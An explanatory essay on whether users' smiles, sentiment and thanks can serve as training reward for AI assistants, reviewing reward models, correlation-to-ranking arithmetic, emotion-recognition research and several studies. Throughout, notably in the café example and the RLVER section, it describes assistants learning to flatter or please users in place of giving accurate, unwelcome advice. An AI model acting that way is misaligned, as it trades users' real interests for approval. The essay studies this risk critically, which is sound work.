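# Does a user's expressed emotion show whether an AI assistant has helped?

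## What does it mean to use a user's emotion as a measure of help?

Companies train AI assistants, which are language models that answer requests in conversation, partly on human judgements of their answers. Some of these judgements could come from users' reactions, such as a smile at the camera, a warmer voice, a "thank you" or an angry message. An affect signal is a machine-readable score of such a reaction, for instance the probability that a face is smiling or a rating of how positive a message sounds. If the signal tracks how much good the assistant did, developers can train on it at almost no cost, but if it tracks something else, they will train the assistant to produce that instead.

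Suppose a woman has saved $60,000 to open a café and asks an assistant whether her plan is sound. The assistant finds that rent and wages will come to $14,000 a month against a realistic gross profit of $6,000, so her savings will last about seven months, and it advises her not to sign the lease. She replies, "Wow. Thanks for nothing," and closes the window. She would probably have thanked the assistant warmly if it had praised the concept and offered a checklist for opening day. If its figures are right, though, that answer would have cost her the savings, and the advice that angered her served her interest.

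In most exchanges, a user's expressed emotion matches whether the assistant helped. Someone who gets a working spreadsheet formula, for example, is usually both pleased and better off. This makes emotion a tempting measure of help, but it is hard to know how far the match extends and whether training can use it.

### Reward, and why developers want it cheaply

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, for each. Training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer about a café, so developers estimate the reward from human judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's choices between alternative answers and train a second model, the reward model,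 to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the assistant generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the assistant more likely to give the kind that scores well. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective".

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to request x. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

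1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))),

and training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. Nobody has to supply an absolute grade, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out; the reward model just has to put each pair in the right order. The same textbook warns against treating the choices as ground truth, since a labeller in a hurry may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

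Collecting these choices can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, according to Lambert, who counts a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one. Paid annotators are also not the people who use the product. Asking users is cheaper, but few give feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which only 1–3% of users gave feedback such as a thumbs up or down. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) notes that asking for direct feedback can also disrupt the user. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users at Meta put a heart on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Han, Chen and colleagues trained on those hearts, but described them as practical proxies and not as true satisfaction.

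Users express emotion without being asked for feedback. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 software developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers gave a thumbs up or down on 0.6% of turns, while a language model detected positive or negative sentiment in their follow-up messages on about 8% of turns. Around seven in eight of these signals were negative. Nam and colleagues suggest that users complain because it can get them a better answer, whereas praise usually gets them nothing. So although sentiment is available for more turns than ratings, it still doesn't distinguish most successes from indifference.

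### From an answer to a number

An assistant's answer makes the user feel something, and the user shows some of that feeling. A detector scores what the user shows, and the training code turns the score into reward. The answer also affects the user's welfare, meaning how well their life goes overall and over time. None of these steps measures welfare, so the reward carries information about it only to the extent that the feeling does.

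In the café plan example, the chain fails at the first step because the user's feeling doesn't match their welfare. Nam and colleagues describe the same problem in programming, where a developer may resent a correct answer they don't understand or like a plausible one with a subtle mistake. Feelings also have causes other than the answer. Someone with a deadline in an hour may reply curtly whether the answer is good or bad.

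Habit, manners and personal aims affect whether and how users express their feelings. People thank an assistant for trying, hide their irritation, or leave without a word once they have what they came for. *Learning through Discernment*, a 2026 paper on a small language model that learns from user feedback, sets such cases aside. Its scoring instructions tell the model that reads the reactions not to treat sarcasm, hedging, silence or thanks for mere effort as a clear verdict. This is prudent, but it excludes much of what users do.

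Sentiment detectors also make mistakes. Nam and colleagues found that their model often classed a message as negative when the developer had only pasted in an error log, so they had to add a step to separate the developer's words from machine output. After that correction, the model's scores matched human labels in 75% of a hand-checked sample. The labellers judged the sentiment in context, not whether the code worked, so the 75% measures only the detector's accuracy and doesn't resolve the earlier problems with using emotion to measure help.

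To turn scores into reward, developers must decide which answer a reaction belongs to and how to treat users who show no reaction. Nam and colleagues credit each message's sentiment to the answer just before it. If the assistant made its mistake three turns earlier, this method penalizes an answer that was not at fault. Lambert also warns about proxies that developers take from implicit data, such as time on a page, without asking how the measurement will interact with later training. For example, if an assistant learns to draw out thanks, that changes how well a "thank you" indicates that it helped.

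### Three accounts of welfare

How much a smile can tell us about welfare depends partly on what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Well-Being* sorts the usual answers into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. This account best supports using expressed emotion as a measure of help, because a sincere smile is at least a sign of what matters. But the balance covers a whole life, and a smile reflects only one moment of it. Jeremy Bentham, the classic hedonist, measured a pleasure by its duration as well as its intensity. By that measure, a minute's delight at a flattering answer counts for little against two years of paying off the debts of a failed café.

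Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The wanted thing must actually happen, whether or not the person feels satisfied. Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that gives its user any experience they like. Someone who wants to write a great novel and only has the experience of writing one has not got what they wanted. The woman with the café plan wants a business that survives, and her smile at the flattering answer would reflect a false belief that she will get one. Some desire theorists define welfare by what a person would want if fully informed, which makes a first reaction an even weaker guide to it. A smile is good evidence of help when the user can check the result immediately, as with code that runs, but poor evidence when the result is months away.

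Objective list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person even when they bring no pleasure and satisfy no desire. Critics find this elitist, and some philosophers respond with a hybrid view, in which such goods count only if the person also enjoys or wants them. On either view, a smile can reflect at most some of what is good for a person. The unwelcome verdict gave the woman knowledge, which she still has despite her anger. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) use a similarly broad idea of human flourishing that includes health, meaning, character and close relationships. They observe that the preferences used to train assistants do not necessarily match it.

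The disagreement between accounts of welfare matters less for training than one might expect, because an affect signal is an incomplete measure of welfare on all of them. Only a hedonist could accept a perfect lifelong record of someone's feelings as a full measure of their welfare, and no affect signal comes close to that. A detector might record only thirty seconds of a conversation.

### People, moments and answers

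"Smiles go with welfare" can mean at least three things. It can mean that people who are better off smile more than people who are worse off (a between-person association), or that a person smiles more than usual when things are going better than usual for them (a within-person association). It can also mean that a user smiles more at the more helpful of two answers to the same request. Training depends on this third claim, and evidence for the first two does not establish it.

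*Disentangling between- and within-person associations of psychological distress and mental well-being* explains that a survey that questions each participant once can establish only between-person associations, because it contains no variation around anyone's own average. Within-person associations can even run in the opposite direction. *Ecological Momentary Assessments and Automated Time Series Analysis* recounts a study by Tennen and Affleck of people with chronic pain. Patients who had more desirable events than others also tended to have more undesirable ones (a correlation of +0.50), presumably because some people have more going on in their lives. Yet on days when a given patient had more desirable events, that patient tended to have fewer undesirable ones (−0.25 on average). *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* summarises a similar finding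 from a comparison by Fisher and colleagues across six samples. Fear and avoidance were always positively related between people, but within some individuals they were unrelated, and within a few they were negatively related.

A user's smiles can track help from one moment to the next without showing which of two answers to the same question is better. Suppose users smile over recipes and frown over tax returns, and assistants happen to be better at recipes. Smiles will then correlate with help, both across a million conversations and within each user's own conversations. Yet they may not show which of two tax answers is right. The topic and the user's temperament add the same amount to both answers' scores, and the Bradley–Terry formula removes that amount by subtracting one score from the other.

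*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) makes this point about language models that grade other models' answers. Their scores can agree well with the truth overall but give little guidance on which answer to pick for a particular request. The experiments cover choosing among finished answers, so extending the point to training is an argument by analogy. The analogy is a good one, because training also depends on differences in reward between answers to the same request. Emotional reactions add a further obstacle, since the woman with the café plan sees only one answer and nobody learns how she would have reacted to the other.

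### What a correlation is worth as a training label

Psychologists usually report the link between two measures as a correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1. Training needs to know how often the signal picks the better of two answers. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, connected the two. For two normally distributed quantities with correlation r, the share of pairs that one quantity ranks in the same order as the other is

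1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The label for a pair of answers is right when the difference in welfare and the difference in score have the same sign. After rescaling, these two differences behave like a point that is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The directions with more welfare cover one half of the plane, the directions with a higher score cover another half, and the angle between the two halves is arccos(r). The differences therefore have opposite signs in a share arccos(r)/π of all directions, and the label is right in the remaining share, 1 − arccos(r)/π, which is Dunlap's formula.

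Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, illustrates it with Karl Pearson's old data on the heights of fathers and sons, which correlate at 0.40: if Joe is taller than Sam, the chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son is 63%. Some other values:

| Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| 0.00 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 53% |
| 0.30 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.70 | 75% |
| 0.90 | 86% |

A correlation of 0.30, which many psychologists would consider worth publishing, therefore gives a label that is wrong on two pairs in five, compared with half for a coin flip.

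The 0.30 correlation may describe only the link between felt emotion and the detector's score. Suppose it does, and that welfare and felt emotion correlate at 0.50. If the answer influences the score only through felt emotion, welfare and the score correlate at 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, and the score ranks about 55% of pairs of answers correctly. Both inputs are illustrative, and both have to hold among answers to the same request.

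This result depends heavily on the condition that welfare and the score are linked only through felt emotion. An answer can also move the score in other ways. For example, a friendly closing question may draw a polite "thanks!" from a user who feels nothing. Let p be the correlation between welfare and score that remains once felt emotion is held constant. The overall correlation is then roughly 0.15 + 0.83p. If p is 0.2, because helpful answers also invite more thanks, the score ranks 60% of pairs correctly. It does very slightly worse than a coin flip if p is −0.2, because unhelpful answers invite more thanks.

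A label can improve a model even when it is far from reliable. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and gaze of paid workers who compared answers from different language models. Reward models given only the text predicted the workers' preferences about 55% of the time, and adding the recorded behaviour raised this to 64%. When they trained eight language models on the predicted preferences, judged quality improved by an average of 0.35 points with the behavioural data and 0.12 without it. However, the reward models were predicting the workers' stated preferences, which are much more closely related to mouse movements than a person's welfare is to a smile.

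*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train an assistant worse than a less accurate model does. This can happen when the scores are so close together that training makes little progress.

Weak labels can still be useful when there are enough of them. If 101 users reacted to the same pair of answers, each with an independent 55% chance of favouring the better one, the majority would favour it about 84% of the time. With 1,001 users, that would rise to more than 99.9%, and popular assistants have far more users than that. But larger numbers only help with errors that come from the users' side, such as a bad mood or poor light on a webcam, and not with errors that come from the answers. If a thousand people had café plans that were bound to fail, most would thank the assistant for a flattering reply, and the extra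 data would only reinforce the reward model's error.

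## How are users' emotional reactions turned into a training reward?

Software records a user's reaction through a camera, a microphone or the user's next message, and a detector turns it into a score. The developers' code assigns that score to something the assistant did. A reward model learns to predict the scores from the text of the conversation, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant using those predictions as the reward. Suppose a webcam had recorded the woman with the café plan scowling at the advice not to sign her lease. If the detector scored the scowl −0.8, the code would attach that score to the advice, and the reward model would learn to predict low scores for similar warnings.

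During training, the reward model predicts how users would react to new answers that no user has seen. When users' reactions differ, it predicts something like their average reaction, so a joke that delights half of them and annoys the other half gets about the same reward as a joke that nobody notices.

Reinforcement learning usually maximises

E[r(s, a)] − γ · D_KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here r(s, a) is the reward model's score for reply a after conversation s, and E is the average over the replies the assistant writes. The second term measures how far the assistant's choice of replies, π, has moved from that of the original model, π₀, and γ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty keeps the assistant fluent. It also limits how far a bad reward can change the assistant's replies, but it doesn't show whether the reward is bad.

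### Which answer caused the reaction?

A detector can time a smile to a fraction of a second, but the code must still link it to its cause, a problem researchers call credit assignment. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, note that people react after a variable delay, sometimes react before an event in anticipation, and sometimes react to something else in the room.

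One remedy is to spread the credit for each reaction over the moments before it. *Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018) describes an early system that did this for button presses, using a Gamma distribution (a lopsided bell curve) to model human reaction times. If people usually react between half a second and two seconds after an event, most of the credit for a smile at the ten-second mark goes to what happened between 8 and 9.5 seconds.

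This works for a game, where events are brief and the player watches all of them. In a conversation, one reaction may concern several turns. Nam and colleagues credited the reaction to the latest answer, which can penalize the only correct answer if the user responds to it with an irritated "Finally!" And when a user reads a long reply, their facial expression may be a reaction to the second paragraph, the last one, or the reply's length.

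### Faces in place of buttons

In TAMER, the early button-press system, a program learns a task entirely from a person's approval and disapproval. One practical weakness is that people press the buttons a lot at first and then largely stop. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) recounts an experiment in which the program was designed to play worse whenever its trainer stopped giving feedback. The trainers gave more feedback, but the program ended up performing worse. Even in this simple setting, the amount of feedback a program receives is a poor guide to how well it is doing.

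Li and colleagues tested whether facial expressions could replace explicit feedback when a trainer gives none. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained a program to play a version of Super Mario by pressing keys to mark its moves as good or bad, while a camera filmed them. The researchers told some visitors that their expressions would also train the program. In fact, only the keypresses did, because the software could not read faces reliably enough in real time. Afterwards, the researchers trained a neural network to predict from a visitor's face whether the keypress was positive or negative. In a simulation, a program could learn the game from these predicted keypresses alone.

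The network predicted more accurately for visitors who believed that their faces mattered, because they exaggerated their expressions. They were using their faces to give instructions, much as they used the keys. The study therefore shows that a deliberate facial expression can replace a button press, which Li and colleagues checked against keypresses and game performance. Users who know that an assistant reads their faces may start to exaggerate their expressions too.

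Several smaller projects had already used expressions as reward. In work that Li and colleagues review, a robot tutor for 34 preschool children used a weighted sum of scores for how positive and how engaged each child looked, with weights that the designers had fixed in advance. A chess-playing robot's reward was the change in a child's apparent mood from before to after the robot offered sympathy.

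Cui and colleagues wanted reactions from people who were not trying to teach. Their 17 participants watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid, earning 6 points for a passenger and losing 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants knew that their pay depended on the taxi's score and that a camera was recording their reactions "for research purposes", but not what the recordings were for. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the points from facial and head movements. Because the network received no information about the game, they could apply it to other tasks.

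Before building the network, the six researchers each watched the participants' faces alongside a disguised version of the game and tried to rank the three kinds of object by value. On average, they ordered about 60% of pairs correctly (a Kendall's τ of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The best researcher ordered 78% correctly (τ of 0.57) and was the only one to beat chance by a statistically significant margin. The trained network could also infer the ranking, improve the taxi's driving from live reactions, and rank a robot arm's attempts at sorting rubbish.

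The pay scheme made this possible by giving every participant a stake in the outcome. The researchers could see from the points exactly how large that stake was at each moment, so they could learn how a grimace related to reward. Cui and colleagues say explicitly that their method needs such a task to start from. They validated the reactions against task reward, which in this experiment was also the participant's own money, visible immediately. A person asking for advice also has a stake, but when they react, no one else knows how large it is, and often they don't either.

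### Sketches that make people smile

Jaques and colleagues used facial expressions to improve a model that drew simple sketches of things such as cats, crabs and rhinoceroses. In a pilot with 7 people and 30 sketches, they compared people's expressions with their ratings of the sketches. Ratings tended to be higher when people showed more contentment (r = 0.58) or amusement (0.55), and lower when they showed more concentration (−0.58) or sadness (−0.41). The researchers therefore chose to reward the first two expressions and penalise the other two.

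That choice fits sketches but would not fit every task. Someone who frowns in concentration at a drawing may be struggling to recognise it, while someone who frowns the same way over a tax form or a proof may finally be understanding it.

They then filmed 28 people looking at 334 sketches. Each sketch starts as a list of 128 numbers, which the drawing model turns into pen strokes. One network learned to predict viewers' expressions from the numbers, and another learned to adjust the numbers so that the predicted expressions improved. In a test with 76 new viewers, the adjusted sketches produced more amusement and less sadness than the originals. In another test, 79 people preferred the adjusted sketch to the original 62% of the time (2,843 choices to 1,770).

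The preference test matters because the model had learned to draw cats with larger, smiling faces, which might make people smile whether or not they think the drawing is good. Facial expressions alone could not have ruled that out. Jaques and colleagues also found viewers smiling at the idea of a machine that draws, at their own faces on the screen, and in one case broadly at a scribble. People tended to look sadder the more sketches they had seen (r = 0.25), so the same sketch would have received a lower reward later in a session.

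Whether people like a sketch is most of what matters about it, so validating against human preference comes close to measuring the goal. Jaques and colleagues also imagined a home assistant that hears frustration in a user's voice and learns not to repeat whatever caused it. They argued that a system motivated by people's expressed satisfaction would be less likely to act against their interests. The café case is a direct counterexample to that argument. Jaques and Rosalind Picard, one of the co-authors, later worked with other colleagues to apply the idea to dialogue, rewarding a chatbot for positive sentiment and laughter in users' messages.

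### One rating for a whole conversation

Asking people after a conversation how it made them feel avoids the detector's errors, but it produces only one rating for dozens of turns. *Global Reward to Local Rewards* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) combines such a rating with facial expressions in a method called GELI. The data came from 1,656 video calls between pairs of people, which averaged 31 minutes and 159 turns. After each call, both people rated how positive or negative they had felt overall.

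The reward model gives every turn a score and learns to make the scores add up to the rating:

session error = (R − Σ r(s, a))²,

where R is the rating and the sum runs over the speaker's turns. One conversation cannot settle how to split R. If a three-turn conversation has a rating of 6, then 2 + 2 + 2 fits perfectly, and so does 9 + 0 − 3. The model has to compare many conversations. If those with personal stories tend to get higher ratings, it gives more credit to stories, although people may also tell more stories when they are already enjoying themselves.

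A single turn also has very little influence on the overall rating. If a speaker takes 80 turns, and each contributes equally and independently to the rating, the quality of any one turn correlates with the rating at only 1/√80, or about 0.11. By Dunlap's formula, the better of two versions of that turn would get the higher rating about 54% of the time, even if nothing else affected how the person felt.

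Lee and colleagues used faces to narrow down how the session's score should be split among its turns. A classifier labelled each turn 1 if the listener's expression looked positive and 0 otherwise. They trained the reward model to minimise a weighted sum of the session error and its error in predicting these labels. Its input was only text, so it had to learn which words tend to please a listener. They then used the reward model to train Llama 2, an open language model from Meta.

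Three hundred crowd workers read extracts from conversations and judged possible next replies. They rated the trained model's replies as positive in 44% of cases, compared with 27% for the original model, and said they would talk to it again in 42% of cases, compared with 28%. The share of sensible replies hardly changed. Lee and colleagues also trained one version on the facial labels alone and another on the sentiment of the other person's words alone. Neither did better than the original model on positivity or willingness to talk again, so the gains depended on also having the self-reported rating.

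Those crowd workers had not taken part in the calls, so the results show that third parties liked the new replies. The human speakers' actual replies scored just 16% for positivity and 17% for talking again, so the judges evidently favoured something warmer or fuller than ordinary speech. The training data contained no examples of an assistant helping anyone, so GELI rewarded pleasant company and was validated against human preference.

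In a follow-up, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Reward Decomposition*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) used a language model instead of a formula to split the rating. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini the transcript and the final rating and told it to divide the rating among one speaker's turns. In one version, they also described the listener's face, gaze and voice in words. When a speaker asked whether the listener had finished college, the text-only version treated the question as neutral or mildly friendly. The version with descriptions scored it clearly negative, presumably because the listener looked or sounded uncomfortable.

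Human judges rated the new method's replies about as warm as GELI's, and more sensible and fluent. They found that 95% of its replies made sense, compared with 87% of GELI's. The descriptions of face and voice only reduced the reward model's error in reproducing the session ratings from 25.0 to 24.3. The method also depends on how o3-mini interprets a conversation, and its scores can shift considerably with small changes in the instructions.

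### Simulated feelings

In *RLVER* (2025), Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on conversations with a simulated user instead of a human. A second language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the user and was given a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from Qwen2.5-7B, it reasoned about how the character would feel, updated an emotion score between 0 and 100, and wrote the character's next message. The reward was the final score divided by 100. Training used 500 scenarios of at most ten turns each, on topics such as academic stress and conflict with other people.

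Simulation makes credit assignment much easier, because the score changes after every reply and nothing else happens in the character's life. Developers can also restart the same character and try a different answer. They can't do this with a real user, so nobody knows how the woman with the café plan would have reacted to the other reply.

But the score only predicts a user's reaction. Wang and colleagues call their rewards "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change from the character's stated personality, history and goals. That makes the scores easier to inspect, but a consistent character can still react differently from real people. As evidence that the simulator is realistic, Wang and colleagues report that its scores correlate with an established psychological questionnaire on relationships and with ratings of empathy.

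On a benchmark of emotional-support conversations, the best version of the trained model scored 79.2, up from 13.3. The share of conversations that ended with the user close to despair (a score below 10) fell from 76% to 9%. General abilities changed little, with accuracy on a set of mathematics problems slipping from 77.8% to 76.6% and a coding score rising from 26.7 to 28.0. However, DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user and the user's emotions in both training and testing, so the benchmark mostly shows that the model learned to please the simulated user it had trained with. The only additional check on its conversational skills was other language models' judgements.

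The model's style moved from −4.5 to +4.1 on a scale where −5 means replies focused on solutions and +5 means replies focused on empathy. It praised users more and expressed deep empathy over eight times as often, while advice stayed rare. Wang and colleagues see this as a shift from shallow solutions to real empathy, and point out that the advice it did give began to improve the simulated user's mood instead of harming it. They may well be right for someone who mainly wants to be heard, but the same habits would leave out the most important part of the answer for someone about to sign a lease.

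Wang and colleagues also tried a more reserved simulated user, who showed less emotion and accepted 33% of the model's approaches instead of 52%. Models trained on this user did worse, even when tested on equally reserved users (44.7 against 59.6 for the best version). They attribute this to the reserved user giving too little feedback for the model to discover what works. An assistant would presumably also learn less from real users who show little emotion, and would pick up its manners mainly from expressive users.

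### The case for rewarding emotion

The most ambitious argument for this kind of training comes from Alan Cowen, an emotion scientist who co-founded Hume AI, which builds software to measure expression in voices and faces. In *Can AI Teach Itself to Improve Our Well-Being?*, Cowen begins with the many algorithms that already learn to maximise engagement, such as clicks and time spent in an app. *An initiative to steer the future of AI*, from the Hume Initiative, a nonprofit linked to the company, says that engagement often reflects enjoyment but also comes from outrage, envy, insecurity and compulsion. Click counts don't distinguish between these causes. An algorithm that measures expressions could treat a user's anger as a sign that something has gone wrong, where an engagement-based system would record a success.

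Cowen also argues that expressions contain more than a questionnaire can capture. In *Hume CEO Alan Cowen on Creating Emotionally Aware AI*, an interview on the technology podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he describes software that takes hundreds of measurements a second from tone of voice, laughs, sighs and facial movements, many of them hard to name. Customers' ratings are noisy, because a low one may only mean that the customer is difficult. The Hume Initiative's *Measuring Well-being* adds that software can record expressions more often than people can fill in surveys, and without the temptation to present oneself well, but it recommends collecting occasional self-reports too.

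In the interview, Cowen distinguishes happiness, the positive emotion of the moment, from well-being, which includes how satisfied people are with their lives. Cowen proposes that, rather than maximise smiles, a system could use people's reactions over minutes, hours and days as its reward, and learn to predict how a decision will affect someone next week, next month and next year. It would then give that prediction priority over the user's immediate request. Cowen calls this "basically the solution to the alignment problem", the problem of getting AI systems to act in people's interests.

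This approach handles the café example well. A system that followed the woman for two years could compare her initial anger with her later relief at still having her savings, and it would rate the honest advice higher. It is also a better measure than engagement, which might reward an assistant for keeping her arguing.

A longer horizon makes it much harder to assign credit to individual conversations. Suppose someone talks to an assistant every day for a year, and each conversation contributes equally and independently to how they feel at the end. Even if nothing else in their life affected the result, its correlation with any one conversation would be 1/√365, or about 0.05, so using it to pick the better of two conversations would be right only 51.7% of the time. Even with millions of users, the system would have to separate the effect of its advice from the circumstances that led people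 to ask for it, since people who ask about debt or illness differ from people who ask about holidays.

Cowen acknowledges that the real test would take years, and suggests first training systems on existing recordings of human interaction to learn how people's actions affect one another's emotions. Such recordings can teach a model what usually pleases or upsets people, but they can teach it which advice leaves people better off only if they connect the advice to what happened later. Jaques, Lee, Wang and their colleagues all stopped measuring at the end of a session or a simulation, so their results cannot show that the longer-term version works.

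Measuring expression in detail doesn't settle what to reward either, because somebody must still decide which patterns count as good and how to combine hundreds of measurements into one number. Cowen himself advises companies with recorded customer calls to have a manager listen to one or two hundred of them and judge whether each went well, then train a model to predict those judgements from expression and language. This is a sensible way to use expressions as evidence, but the standard for a good call still comes from a person who knows what the call was for.

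Hume AI's 2024 announcement, *Hume Raises $50M Series B and Releases New Empathic Voice Interface*, presented a voice assistant that "learns from users' reactions to self-improve by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". In it, Cowen criticised other AI systems for relying on "superficial human ratings" and proposed learning directly from "proxies of human happiness". The announcement gave no measurements of whether users became happier.

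In January 2026, eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026) reported that Cowen and several engineers were leaving Hume AI to join Google DeepMind under a licensing agreement. HIT Consultant's *Hume AI Taps Appen Veteran Andrew Ettinger as CEO* (2026) described the company's new direction as research infrastructure. Hume AI still holds that "algorithms should be guided by our emotions", but it now describes its business as data and evaluation for voice AI. It sells other developers speech datasets, tests and a reinforcement learning "gym" for voice models, whose training signal comes from human preference data.

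## Does a face show what a person feels?

Training an assistant on users' facial expressions makes sense only if a camera can detect what they feel. Many people assume it can, because each emotion seems to have its own facial configuration, or pattern of muscle movements, such as a smile for happiness, a scowl for anger and a frown for sadness. *Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) calls this the common view. It gives the example of Microsoft's claim that a program could detect seven emotions from video of a face because people in all cultures express them with particular configurations.

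### Reliability and specificity

The common view is that facial expressions are both reliable and specific signs of feelings, and these two claims need separate evidence. Reliability is how often people who have a feeling show the expression, such as how often angry people scowl. Specificity is how rarely people show the expression without the feeling, such as how rarely they scowl when they aren't angry. The likelihood that a scowling person is angry depends on both, and on how common anger is.

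Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant and its answers anger 100 of them. If all 100 scowl, reliability is perfect. But if 450 of the other 900 also scowl, because they are concentrating or sitting in bright sunlight, only 100 of the 550 scowls (18%) come from angry users. A reward that penalised scowls would mostly penalise answers that had angered nobody. Now suppose that only 10 of the angry users scowl and nobody else does. Every scowl indicates anger, but the reward would not penalise the answers that angered the other 90 users.

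Experiments usually test a weaker claim, that people make the expected face more often than chance. Angry people could scowl more often than chance and still scowl rarely. Barrett and colleagues therefore adapted cut-offs from earlier research, counting a rate of 70–90% as strong evidence for the common view, 40–69% as moderate and 20–39% as weak.

### How often the expected face appears

In a typical experiment, researchers show people a picture or film clip meant to arouse an emotion, ask them what they feel, and film their faces. Trained coders then record each visible muscle movement using the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which describes movements without interpreting them.

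Barrett and her four co-authors, who came from different theoretical traditions, reviewed more than 1,000 findings about facial movements and emotion. In an article from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2019), Barrett says people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* gives about 35%, which includes partial scowls. By either figure, angry people usually do something else with their faces, and may cry, smile or gasp.

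At a rate of 25%, 25 of the 100 angry users in the example would scowl. If 10% of the other 900 also scowled, only 22% of the 115 scowling users would be angry. For at least half of them to be angry, fewer than 3% of the other users could scowl. Most studies don't report how often people make an expression without feeling the matching emotion, so the literature doesn't show whether such a low rate is realistic. For the same reason, Barrett and colleagues could give no overall figure for specificity.

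*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) provides the most systematic figures on how reliably faces show emotion. It combines studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise in three meta-analyses. The first included only studies that used the Facial Action Coding System (FACS) to look for the complete expected expression, which appeared in an average of 13% of emotional episodes. The second also counted partial expressions and included studies that measured expressions in other ways, which raised the average to 23%. The third found an average correlation of .30 between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how intensely their faces showed it.

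The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Happiness, which matters most for a reward, fell between them. Barrett and colleagues used an earlier version of the meta-analysis, which covered 76 studies and 4,487 people. Depending on the emotion, the expected face appeared in 11% to 35% of episodes, and the correlation between feeling and expression ranged from .06 to .45. Even at 35%, most episodes of happiness would pass without the expected smile.

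Even very happy people may not show the expected smile. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. The researchers looked for the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth. Many psychologists regard it as the sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners showed one in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second, and interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than reported happiness did. People can also produce a Duchenne smile deliberately when they aren't happy, so it has problems with specificity too.

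Barrett and colleagues conclude that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not reliably or specifically enough for anyone to infer an emotion from the face alone. In their view, the meaning of a facial movement depends on the person, the situation and the culture, and software said to detect emotions actually detects movements.

### A large effect can still be a poor label

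Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from Durán and Fernández-Dols's numbers, that feelings and faces go together rather well by the standards of social psychology. They point out that the association is up to 50% larger than a typical effect in the field and larger than about three in four of the effects found by earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology.

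They also argue that the meta-analyses left out evidence that would have shown a stronger link between facial expression and emotion. Durán and Fernández-Dols's primary analyses excluded studies that follow the same person across several emotional moments. These studies are more relevant to training because their results don't depend on differences in how expressive people generally are.

The other disputed exclusion is amusement, which Durán and Fernández-Dols left out of their main analysis of happiness. Witkower and colleagues think including it would have produced a larger effect. They may be right, but if amusement shows on the face more dependably than quiet satisfaction does, a reward for smiling will favour an assistant that amuses someone with a joke over one that helps them with a correct tax calculation.

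The two sides can both be right, because they apply different standards. A correlation of .30 is good evidence that a connection exists, and few single causes explain more of human behaviour. But training labels with that correlation would rank only about 60% of pairs of answers correctly, by the formula introduced earlier. Ranking 90% correctly would require a correlation of about .95.

The measured link between feeling and face may be weak partly because self-reports are unreliable. People can misjudge their feelings or struggle to name them, and Barrett and colleagues found no measurement of the body or brain that could replace asking. Suppose two reports of the same feeling would correlate at only .6. Correcting for that noise would raise the correlation between feeling and face from .30 to .30/√.6, or about .39, and the share of correctly ranked pairs from 60% to 63%. The correction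 should leave in errors in reading the face, because a reward based on those readings would contain them too.

### What a reward needs from a smile

Even if pleased users seldom smile, a reward based on smiles can be right about most of the pairs of answers it labels. Consider pairs in which one answer pleased its user and the other didn't. If only one user smiles, that user's answer is labeled as the one that pleased. Suppose pleased users smile 22% of the time, the average rate across emotions in Barrett and colleagues' review, and other users smile 5% of the time. Only the pleased user smiles in 0.22 × 0.95, or 21%, of the pairs, and only the other user smiles in 0.78 × 0.05, or 4%. In the remaining 75%, both smile or neither does, so the pair gets no label. The labels are therefore right in 21 of every 25 labeled pairs, or 84%.

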